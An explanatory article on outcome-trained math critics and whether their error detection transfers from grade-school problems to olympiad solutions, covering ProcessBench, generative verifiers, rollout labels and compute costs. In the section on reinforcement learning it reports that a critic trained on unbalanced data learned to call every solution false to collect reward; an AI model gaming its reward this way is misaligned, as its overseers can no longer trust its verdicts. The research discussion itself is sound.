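# Do math critics trained on easy problems still find errors in competition-level solutions?

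## What is an outcome-trained math critic, and what would transfer mean?

A math critic is a language model that judges whether a worked solution to a math problem is correct. Many critics also identify the first wrong step. Developers use critics to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, to filter training data, and to supply the reward when they train another model to solve problems. The model that wrote the solution is called the *generator*.

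A critic needs marked solutions to learn from, but having people mark mathematics line by line is slow and expensive. The usual shortcut is to mark a solution right if its final answer matches a known answer, and wrong otherwise. This mark is an *outcome label*. A critic trained using these labels, with no human marks on individual steps, is an *outcome-trained critic*.

Outcome labels are easiest to get for easy problems, but critics would be most useful on hard ones. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions and had human experts mark the first error in each. The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they still hesitated on competition problems when they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Unsolved problems have no reference solutions. Supervising AI systems on work that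 people cannot mark themselves is called *scalable oversight*. Training critics on easy problems is one possible way to do this, provided that what they learn carries over to harder ones.

### One wrong solution

ProcessBench contains a short example. The problem is to find the integer $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. A small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote roughly this (the benchmark numbers steps from zero):

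- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to $n = 28$, but the right answer is 152. Step 2 drops a minus sign, since the correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Step 3 is valid algebra that follows from a false premise. Whether to call it wrong is debatable, so Zheng and colleagues score only the first error.

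They gave the problem and the numbered steps to QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model, and told it to return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The model went through the steps in order, stopped at the symmetry claim, tested it with θ = 30°, found that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, and returned 2. A critic like this, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, is a *generative critic*. Some other critics return only a single number for the whole solution. A *process reward model* (PRM) returns only a score or a right-or-wrong mark for each step.

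The outcome label for the same solution would be just "wrong", a single bit with no information about step 2. An outcome-trained critic can learn about bad trigonometric identities only from a great many such labels.

### Where the labels come from

For the easiest problems, labelling takes little more than comparing two strings. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) puts every final answer in a marked box and follows fixed formatting rules, so that a program can compare the boxes and treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) needs a more complex checker, which includes a numerical tolerance and an algebra library that checks whether the difference between two expressions is zero.

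Further up, rules start to fail. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Omni-MATH*, give the case of a reference answer that reads $m \neq 1$ and a model that answered "every integer $m \geq 2$". The two are equivalent, because the problem is about positive integers, but it takes some reasoning to see it. In a sample of 200 Omni-MATH problems, only 74% had answers of a kind that rules can easily extract. Gao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o do the comparing, and it agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 test cases. Proofs are worse still, since they usually have no final answer to compare. (And a label can be wrong about the reasoning at any level, because a flawed argument sometimes lands on the right number.)

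Hard problems also produce mostly "wrong" labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that, before training, a solver failed all 8 attempts on 823 of 5,584 MATH training problems. Every attempt on those 823 problems is labeled "wrong", so a critic has no correct solution to compare with the failures.

### Three ways to turn labels into a critic

The original recipe comes from OpenAI. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a classifier on it that they called a verifier. The procedure went like this:

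1. Fine-tune a generator for two passes over the training problems. (With longer training its solutions became too alike.)
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and attach an outcome label to each one.
3. Train a separate language model, for one pass, to predict the label from the problem and the solution.

The verifier outputs a probability that the solution is correct. By default it predicts this after every token rather than only at the end of the solution, which slowed learning at first but reduced overfitting. At test time the researchers sampled 100 new solutions per problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest.

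With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that had none, so the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. When there were few training problems, though, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised the right answers before it learned anything general about reasoning.

Two of Cobbe and colleagues' secondary results matter more for transfer than their main result. First, performance rose with the number of sampled solutions up to 400 and then fell, which they attribute to the risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Second, a verifier much smaller than its generator was still remarkably effective. They suggest that the verifier may often use "relatively coarse heuristics" to sort a given generator's solutions rather than check them thoroughly. If so, there is no particular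 reason to expect it to keep working with a different generator, or on problems where wrong solutions have different telltale signs.

It is also possible to squeeze step scores out of the same final answers. Cut the solution off after step $t$, have a model finish it $K$ times, and count how often it reaches the known answer $a^*$:

$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ that end in } a^*}{K}$$

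This is a *rollout label*. In the cosine example, a decent model continuing from step 1 should often get to 152. Continuing from step 2, which contains the false identity, it mostly should not, and the drop between the two marks the error. A PRM then learns to predict these values, or a right-or-wrong version of them, for every step. The best-known example is Math-Shepherd, a PRM from 2024. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses the same method to check a finished critic. If the step the critic flagged really is the error, success should drop once the continuations start after that step. Zheng and colleagues point out that the labels depend heavily on which model does the continuing. A strong model may correct a bad step, which then gets a good score.

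The remaining method is reinforcement learning on the verdict itself. The critic writes out its reasoning and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". If $v$ is the verdict and $y$ the outcome label, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and training makes high-reward replies more likely. *SWE-Critix* (2026) applies nearly the same rule to coding agents, with software tests in place of the known answer and −1 in place of 0. The attraction is that nobody has to write model critiques for most of the data. In that project, 91.3% of the training examples had test results and no written reasoning.

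A critic can exploit this rule by always answering "incorrect", which scores 0.8 on average if 80% of the training solutions are wrong. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that on unbalanced data, a math critic tended to call every solution false. The remedy was to balance the right and wrong solutions. Hard problems produce mostly wrong solutions, so always answering "incorrect" scores higher as the training problems get harder, which is another practical reason to train on easy ones.

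Of these methods, only rollout labels provide information about individual steps. A classifier trained on whole solutions, or a critic rewarded only for its verdict, is not directly trained to locate errors. Testing either one on finding the first error therefore measures a skill it could only have learned indirectly.

### The ladder of problem sets

AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings*, from the contest-training company Art of Problem Solving, rates contest math problems on a rough common scale of difficulty from 1 (ordinary school word problems) to 10 (problems too hard and long even for most top contests). The ratings below for GSM8K and MATH as a whole are estimates by Gao and colleagues, who took their scale from it.

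| Problem set | Rough rating | Sample problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? | 80 |
| MATH, levels 1 to 5 | about 2 overall | Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones. How many different pairs can he choose? | 7 |
| AIME | 2 to 7 | For how many integers $k$ from −500 to 500 does $\log(kx) = 2\log(x+2)$ have exactly one real solution? | 501 |
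| OlympiadBench | no overall rating | A die has faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double; if even, all even faces halve. What is the chance of a 2 on the second roll? | 2/9 |
| Omni-MATH | 1 to 10 | For a prime $p$, put the numbers 1 to $p^2$ in a $p \times p$ grid. A move adds 1 to, or subtracts 1 from, a whole row or column. How many arrangements can reach all zeros? | $2(p!)^2$ |
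| IMO and Putnam proofs | 6 to 10 (IMO) | Coins have values $1/n$ for positive integers $n$. Given finitely many, worth at most 99½ in total, prove that they split into 100 or fewer groups worth at most 1 each. | a proof |

The AIME is an American high-school exam that helps select students for the national olympiad. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, and the Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates.

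The benchmarks overlap a good deal in difficulty. MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school contests, rated from 1 for a subject's easiest problems to 5 for its hardest. It includes AIME problems at level 5. So the training data for a critic "trained on MATH" includes some fairly hard problems, unless the researchers used only the lower levels.

The word "olympiad" can also overstate how hard the problems are. A good high-school student can do the die problem in a few minutes. About two thirds of OlympiadBench's 8,476 problems, which cover physics as well as mathematics, are at the level of the Chinese college entrance exam. Over half of Omni-MATH's 4,428 problems come from a single competition, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and 682 come from introductory contests. Only 477 come from the top tier that includes the IMO and the Putnam, and these all have checkable answers because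 the annotators removed proof problems. OlympiadBench kept 1,748 proof problems, but its automatic scoring can't grade them.

Hardness also depends on the solver. Epoch AI found that publicly available models scored above 95% on 2025 contest problems rated up to 5, while none had solved a problem rated 9. Models have improved since then. Later generators routinely solve many of the "olympiad" problems that critics struggled with in papers from 2024.

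### The scores

For a plain accept-or-reject verdict there are two rates to keep track of:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{correct solutions accepted}}{\text{all correct solutions}}, \qquad \text{true negative rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect solutions rejected}}{\text{all incorrect solutions}}$$

ProcessBench is stricter about flawed solutions. Rejecting one earns nothing unless the critic also names the right step. Write $A_{\text{flawed}}$ for the share of flawed solutions in which the critic locates the first error, and $A_{\text{sound}}$ for the share of sound solutions that it passes. The main score, *first-error F1*, is their harmonic mean:

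$$F_1 = \frac{2\, A_{\text{flawed}}\, A_{\text{sound}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{sound}}}$$

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, whereas the usual F1 in statistics combines precision and recall. A critic with 30% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones has a plain mean of 60% but an F1 of $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.45$, or 45%. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model that Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as a critic, had similar accuracies on Omni-MATH solutions, 28.2% and 90.5%, for an F1 of 43.0%. The harmonic mean is meant to penalize critics that accept nearly every solution. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 98.3% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but located only 0.9% of the errors, so its F1 is 1.8%, even though its plain mean is almost 50%.

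*Best-of-N* measures how useful a critic is for choosing among solutions. A generator samples $N$ solutions to each problem, the critic scores them, and the result is how often the highest-scoring solution is right. This depends on the generator as well as the critic. On 500 Omni-MATH problems, a Qwen2.5-Math generator was right 40.8% of the time with one sample, and at least one of 32 samples was right on 67.2% of problems. Picking at random from the 32 would therefore score about 41%, and no critic could exceed 67.2%.

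*Gain over base* is the trained critic's score minus the same model's score on the same test before critic training. *Easy-to-hard transfer* is performance on hard problems after training only on labels for easier ones.

### What changes on the way up, and what "transfers" can mean

Moving a critic from GSM8K to olympiad problems makes the mathematics harder, but the solutions are usually also longer and the generators stronger. In ProcessBench, all three change together. Flawed solutions average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, and Zheng and colleagues left the weaker generators out of the two olympiad subsets because those generators solved too few of the problems.

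Each change could make a critic less accurate by itself. With harder mathematics, the critic may not be able to judge whether a step is valid. Longer solutions are a problem even when every step is easy. If a critic wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, it passes a sound 5-step solution 90% of the time and a sound 20-step solution only 67% of the time. A stronger generator makes fewer crude mistakes, so the errors that remain may be the ones that coarse heuristics miss. A falling F1 curve doesn't show which change caused the drop. Separating them requires an experiment that holds some of them fixed, for instance by having several generators solve the same problems.

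"Transfers" can also mean more than one thing. The strictest meaning is that accuracy stays level as the problems get harder, and a weaker one is that the gain over the base model persists. Suppose critic training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75% on easy problems and from 30% to 45% on hard ones. Accuracy still drops by 30 points from easy to hard problems, but it dropped by the same 30 points before training. The full 15-point gain carried over to the hard problems, so it would be odd to say that the training failed to transfer.

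In practice, the most important meaning of transfer is that the critic remains useful for choosing solutions or training a solver. Keeping the same accuracy on harder problems doesn't guarantee this. For example, a critic might accept 90% of correct solutions and reject 70% of incorrect ones at every difficulty. If 80% of the solutions to easy problems are correct, then 92% of those it accepts are correct. If only 20% of the solutions to hard problems are correct, that figure falls to 43%.

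In Omni-MATH, Gao and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose among solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, and it did not improve accuracy. A single solution was right 36.2% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the best of 8 and 36.0% for the best of 256. They mostly blame the reward model for failing to pick out the right solutions. However, a critic that gives lower scores to every solution on hard problems can still choose well, because best-of-N only needs a right solution to outscore the wrong ones *on the same problem*.

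## Do verifiers trained on grade-school problems help on competition problems?

A critic trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, can pick out better answers to MATH problems. The most direct evidence comes from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025; first appeared August 2024), in which critics trained this way chose among 32 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The best critic's choice was right 44.6% of the time, compared with 28% for a single solution.

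MATH is easy for current models, so the result is partly out of date. But the gap between training and test problems was unusually wide, wider than the gap between MATH levels 1–3 and levels 4–5 that Sun, Yu and colleagues studied.

### How the critic learned

Classifiers like OpenAI's original GSM8K critic output a score without writing anything. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was why classifiers miss errors. Their hypothesis was that "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification". So they trained a generative critic, which they call GenRM-CoT, in four steps:

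1. Sample 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 GSM8K training problems from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, and give each an outcome label. Keep at most 16 right and 16 wrong solutions per problem.
2. Have Gemini 1.0 Pro grade each solution step by step *with a reference solution in view*. The reference can be any model-written solution that reached the right answer.
3. Throw away critiques whose verdict disagrees with the outcome label. If no more than half of the critiques of a solution agree with its label, throw them all away, since the label itself may be misleading.
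4. Fine-tune a smaller model from Google's Gemma family to write the surviving critiques without seeing the reference.

The reference solution matters because a critique that guesses its verdict has a 50% chance of passing the filter in step 3. When a 7-billion-parameter critic chose among 16 GSM8K solutions, accuracy was 91.7% if the training critiques came from a grader with a reference solution and 87.8% if they did not.

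The critic also learned to write correct solutions. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{critiques}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{solutions}}$$

with $\lambda = 1/4$ for GSM8K. Some practice at solving made the critic better at judging, but too much made it worse.

At test time the critic writes $K$ separate critiques of the same solution. If $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution and $c_i$ the $i$-th critique, the score is

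$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_i)$$

where $p(\text{Yes})$ is the probability that the critic assigns to "Yes" when asked, after its critique, whether the answer is correct. The main results use $K = 32$. Any one critique may contain a reasoning error of its own, and averaging makes that less damaging.

This critic is outcome-trained in the sense that no person marked any steps, but it was trained on step-by-step critiques from Gemini 1.0 Pro as well as correct-or-incorrect labels. Gemini 1.0 Pro is a more capable model than the Gemma models being trained. The classifier used for comparison got only the labels, so some of the generative critic's advantage may come from Gemini's critiques rather than from being able to write before judging. Copying Gemini can't explain all of the advantage, though, because the trained Gemma critics chose better answers than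 Gemini 1.0 Pro did when Zhang and colleagues prompted it to judge solutions directly, also with 32 votes.

### What happened on MATH

The 9-billion-parameter generative critic matched the classifier's best-of-32 accuracy with only 5 solutions, 6.4 times fewer. On GSM8K the reduction was only 1.2-fold, so writing out critiques helped much more on the harder problems. With the same number of solutions, the critic also beat majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no critic.

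It beat the classifier at all five MATH difficulty levels and did especially well in prealgebra and algebra, which are close to grade-school work, and in precalculus, which is not. On the abstract algebra questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 53.5%.

Larger critics did better on MATH, whether they were classifiers or generative critics, across models of 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. The generative critics beat the classifiers at every size. All of them were trained on GSM8K, which doesn't teach concepts such as parametrized lines, so the larger models' extra skill presumably comes from mathematics they learned in pretraining. Critic training plausibly taught the models a procedure (go line by line, redo the calculation, compare), which they then applied to that mathematics.

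Accuracy was lower on the harder problems, however. A 7-billion-parameter generative critic judged about nine in ten GSM8K solutions correctly, while verdict accuracy across the critics on MATH was between two thirds and three quarters. If the MATH solutions came in their natural proportions, only 28% were right, so a critic that rejected everything would have done about as well, scoring 72%. Such a critic would be useless for choosing among solutions, so the best-of-32 result shows that the trained critics had learned more than to reject everything. But they were much more useful for ranking solutions to the same problem than for judging whether any one solution was right.

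The experiment also doesn't measure how much training improved the base model. For the untrained comparison on math problems, Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro rather than the Gemma models they trained. We can't credit the improvement to the labels on easy problems because we don't know how well Gemma-2 9B would have chosen MATH answers before its GSM8K training.

### A slip in algebra

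In one of the paper's MATH examples, a line starts at the point $(8, -1)$ and moves 2 across and 3 up for each unit of a parameter $t$. The task is to find $m$ and $b$ in $y = mx + b$. The solution correctly finds $t = (x-8)/2$ and substitutes it to get $y = -1 + 3(x-8)/2$, but then simplifies this to $\frac{3}{2}x - \frac{23}{2}$. The constant should be $-1 - 12 = -13$.

The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.83. The generative critic accepted the first two steps, expanded the third itself, got $-13$, and rejected the solution. Neither had critic training beyond GSM8K.

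This critique makes a good catch, but the score averaged over 32 critiques was 0.44, so many of the others must have leaned towards "Yes". The critic as a whole was right by only a small margin, though that may still be enough for best-of-32.

The paper's other two MATH examples are similar. One solution treats $\sqrt{49+4}$ as $\sqrt{49} + \sqrt{4}$. The other replaces $\sqrt{2.5^2 - 0.7^2}$ with $2.5 - 0.7$, which the classifier scored at 0.9993. The critic caught both errors. A careful person can find all three errors by redoing a line of arithmetic or elementary algebra, without understanding a strategy or noticing a missing case. A critic that had learned only to recalculate would catch them all, but olympiad solutions can contain errors that recalculation won't reveal.

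A critic can also reject a wrong solution without finding the error. In one of the paper's GSM8K examples, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of the time went on editing. The solution correctly adds up the total, 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 without converting the minutes to hours. The critic rejected it with an averaged score of 0.25, compared with the classifier's 0.84. But in the printed critique, the critic first objects to the correct sum, saying that the 90 minutes needed converting, although the solution had already written them as 1.5. In another example, about two people's ages, the critic passed the line that contained the original mistake and flagged only the conclusion. First-error scoring would give no credit for either of these correct rejections, even though both were on grade-school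 problems, the kind the critic had trained on.

Best-of-32 accuracy can't detect this sort of failure. Measuring it takes solutions with the first wrong step marked, as in ProcessBench.

### Longer word lists

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer more cleanly, on tasks where the rule stays the same and only the length grows. In one task the model joins the last letters of the words in a list, so "Jacob, Vivian" gives "b n", and in the other it sorts words alphabetically. They trained a 2-billion-parameter critic on lists of two to four words, then had it choose among 32 answers for lists of six words in the first task and five in the second.

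Across the two tasks, accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%. A perfect critic could have done only slightly better with the same samples, because the generator often produced no right answer.

A program generated the training critiques here, so they contained no errors, and checking the sixth letter takes the same operation as checking the second. Going from GSM8K to MATH changes the operations, so the word-list results are probably an upper limit on how well this training can transfer.

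### The price of 32 votes

Judging 32 solutions with 32 critiques each takes 1,024 critiques per problem. Even with the 6.4-fold saving, judging 5 solutions takes 160 critiques, while the classifier reads each of 32 solutions only once. Could the same computing power help more if used to sample extra solutions and take a majority vote?

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested this directly. Counting in units of one solution, they put the cost of $S$ solutions with $V$ critiques each at

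$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where $\lambda$ is here the length of a critique relative to a solution. This assumes that the same size of model does both jobs. Majority voting has $V = 0$ and costs just $S$. For their trained critics $\lambda$ was 2, so 32 solutions with 32 critiques each cost as much as 2,080 solutions.

The study used a recipe close to GenRM's, but trained its critic on MATH instead of GSM8K, with training critiques written by GPT-4o. A Llama-3.1-8B critic with 32 votes looked four times as efficient as majority voting when only the number of solutions was counted. Including the critiques, it needed 8 times more compute to match majority voting.

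| Model, as generator and critic | Test | Compute to match majority voting | Improvement over the best majority vote | Compute for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained critic | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained critic | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained critic | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
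| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Majority voting is hard to beat with few solutions, but it soon stops improving as more are added. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, it levelled off at around 128 solutions. A critic can select a right answer even when a wrong one is more common, which voting can never do. This ability should matter more on hard problems, where right answers are rarer. Consistent with this, the trained critic's relative advantage over voting was larger on MATH level 5 than on level 1, reaching 30%.

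Only the AIME row tests easy-to-hard transfer, because its critic trained on MATH alone. The "almost double" result may reflect a difference of only a handful of problems, since the 2024 AIME has just 30 and a model of this size probably solves few of them. The jump in difficulty is also smaller than from GSM8K to MATH, because MATH already contains AIME problems.

Singhi and colleagues make a comparison that the GSM8K study lacks, between a trained critic and the same model with only a prompt. On MATH, the trained Llama-3.1-8B critic matched the prompted model while using up to 16 times less compute, and it did better overall. Critic training therefore helped, at least on the kind of problem it covered.

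### Newer models

Majority voting has remained a strong alternative to verifiers in later work with reasoning models. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on outcome labels and used it on AIME 2025 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A single solution was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 solutions, the one the classifier scored highest was right 60.8% of the time, and the majority answer was right 66.6% of the time. Weighting the votes by the classifier's scores raised accuracy to 68.8%.

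The classifier added only 2% to the compute used to write the solutions. A trained generative critic writing one critique per solution used over 50% more compute than the solutions themselves, and it stayed behind the weighted vote up to 128 solutions, the most the researchers tried. With two critiques per solution, which worked best, it pulled ahead only once the compute budget was about 10% above that needed to sample 32 solutions. The GSM8K critics showed a similar but weaker pattern. When Zhang and colleagues used critic scores to weight votes on MATH, the generative critic's saving over the classifier shrank from 6.4-fold to 2.5-fold.

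Montgomery and colleagues trained their classifier on problems that ranged from school exercises to olympiads, so their results provide little evidence about transfer from easy labels. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) also provides little. It compared a step-checking system, which either certifies an answer or declines to, with votes from Qwen3-14B at roughly equal output length. Of the 105 answers the system certified, 92 (88%) were right, compared with 29 of the 35 answers (83%) on which all eight sampled solutions agreed. That gap is less than two problems in 35, much too small to settle which method is more accurate.

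None of these comparisons repeats the jump from GSM8K to MATH, and there is reason to doubt that the original gain would be the same size with other models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on tasks that included GSM8K and AIME, using prompted critics rather than trained ones. The benefit depended heavily on which critic judged which generator. It was largest when the two came from different model families and smallest when a model judged its own work. The GSM8K critics chose among MATH solutions from one fixed generator, so their 16.6-point gain was measured only for that pairing. Newer generators may also leave fewer errors for a critic to catch. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and a generator can catch a slip like $-\frac{23}{2}$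 by checking its own work.

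## How far does error detection fall between GSM8K and olympiad problems?

In the first ProcessBench results, most critics' F1 scores for finding the first error were between about a third and 70% lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. The best critic, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, had a 12% drop. Training labels explain much of the difference between critics, but scores also fell for models with no critic training. Recent models reject nearly all the flawed olympiad solutions, but they name the wrong step in a fifth to a quarter of them.

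### Building ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then re-split every solution into steps of comparable size, because models break up their work differently. The benchmark has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 for each of the other sets, half with a correct final answer and half with a wrong one.

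Three experts looked for the first error in each solution, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed (about 30%) and the few that had a wrong final answer but no error the experts could find (under 1%).

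The discarded solutions probably include many of the hardest to judge, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If so, an unfiltered set of olympiad solutions would be harder for critics than the benchmark's set, and error detection would fall more steeply from GSM8K to olympiad problems than the benchmark shows.

### The size of the fall

Math-Shepherd learned from rollout labels on GSM8K and MATH problems. The RLHFlow project's PRMs use roughly the same method, but with a Llama 3.1 base model and different generators. Skywork's PRM builds on Qwen2.5-Math, a family of math models.

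Zheng and colleagues trained the fourth PRM by replacing the output layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a right-or-wrong classifier and fine-tuning the model on PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people marked some 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems. They first removed any problem that also appears in ProcessBench. This critic therefore learned from human step labels rather than from outcomes. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, which are general models, only a prompt.

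| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Share of GSM8K F1 left on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 0.50 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral 8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 0.31 |
| Skywork 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 0.68 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 0.88 |

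The last column makes it easier to compare critics with different GSM8K scores. Skywork scores slightly higher than the PRM800K critic on GSM8K, but less than half as high on Omni-MATH.

But the ratio makes critics that were weak on GSM8K look better than they are. Math-Shepherd keeps 0.50 of its score and Skywork 0.30, yet they finish within three points of each other. Llama-3-8B, prompted as a critic, keeps 0.96, the highest ratio of any critic mentioned so far, because its score was already low and fell only from 13.1 to 12.6. The ratio for o1-mini is 0.88, even though its failure rate on flawed solutions more than doubled, from 11% to 25%.

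There is also a floor to consider. Take a guesser that accepts a fraction $p$ of solutions at random and, in all the others, flags whichever step number is most often the first error. If that step number is right for a fraction $q$ of flawed solutions, the guesser's accuracies are $p$ on sound solutions and $(1-p)q$ on flawed ones. With the best choice of $p$, its F1 is

$$F_1^{\text{guess}} = \frac{2}{\left(1 + 1/\sqrt{q}\right)^2}$$

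On Omni-MATH many of the first errors fall in steps 1 to 5, so $q$ might be 0.15 to 0.2, which gives the guesser an F1 of 16% to 19%. RLHFlow-Mistral's 15.8 is no better than that, and Skywork's 21.0 is only a little better. The 70% fall in their scores therefore understates the loss, because these two had little error-finding ability left on olympiad problems.

### Missed errors and false alarms

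Accuracy fell on both flawed and sound solutions:

| Critic | First error located, GSM8K → Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, GSM8K → Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 32.4 → 14.2 | 91.7 → 73.0 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral 8B | 33.8 → 9.6 | 99.0 → 45.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 61.8 → 14.0 | 82.9 → 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1 → 29.8 | 95.3 → 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 → 45.2 | 91.2 → 65.6 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 → 74.8 | 97.9 → 91.7 |

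Lower accuracy on flawed solutions explains more of the drop in F1 than lower accuracy on sound ones. Skywork's F1 on Omni-MATH was 21. It would have been 24 if Skywork had kept its GSM8K accuracy on sound solutions, and 50 if it had instead kept its GSM8K accuracy on flawed ones. The gap is smaller for GPT-4o, whose F1 would have risen from 53.5 to 60 in the first case and 68 in the second.

Some of this drop may not come from missed errors, because flagging the wrong step also counts as a failure. Skywork wrongly flagged 58% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, and it presumably also flagged correct early steps in many flawed solutions before reaching the real mistake. The PRM800K critic flagged only 14% of correct solutions, so most of its drop from 53.1 to 29.8 probably comes from errors it overlooked or noticed too late.

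### Are rollout labels to blame?

Zheng and colleagues suspect that the rollout labels are at fault. They argue that a process reward model (PRM) may learn which mistakes the model completing the solution can recover from, and then misjudge steps written by other models. They add that flawed steps on hard problems often still lead to right answers, which makes the labels less accurate.

Their comparison can't settle this, because the PRMs differ in base model as well as labels. For Skywork, they also give only the base model, not how the labels were made. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) provide much better evidence in a follow-up from the same Alibaba group, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on four sets of labels, two of which cover the same 860,000 solutions. In one of these two sets, a step was labeled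 correct if any of 8 rollouts continuing from it reached the known answer. In the other, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution and judged the steps directly.

| Labels used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted, 8 votes) | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 0.47 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 0.12 |
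| Rollouts, 860,000 new solutions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 0.27 |
| Model judge, same 860,000 solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 0.59 |
| Human marks, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 0.65 |

With the base model held fixed, the choice of labels makes a large difference. The new rollout labels gave the best GSM8K score of the four sets but the second-worst on Omni-MATH. They added 47 points over the prompted base model on GSM8K and 7 on Omni-MATH, while human marks on MATH problems added 41 and 32. The Math-Shepherd data added 36 points on GSM8K but left the model 5 points worse than the prompted base model on Omni-MATH. These gains are rough, since a 7-billion-parameter model may do badly at the prompted task partly because it handles the instructions poorly, but this affects every row equally and can't explain why the rows differ.

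So rollout labels seem to be a large part of the problem. Dependence on one generator, however, seems a poor explanation for the fall on harder problems. A mismatch between generators should hurt at every level of difficulty, but the rollout-trained critic did best on the GSM8K subset, which also contains solutions from many unfamiliar models, more than the olympiad subsets do.

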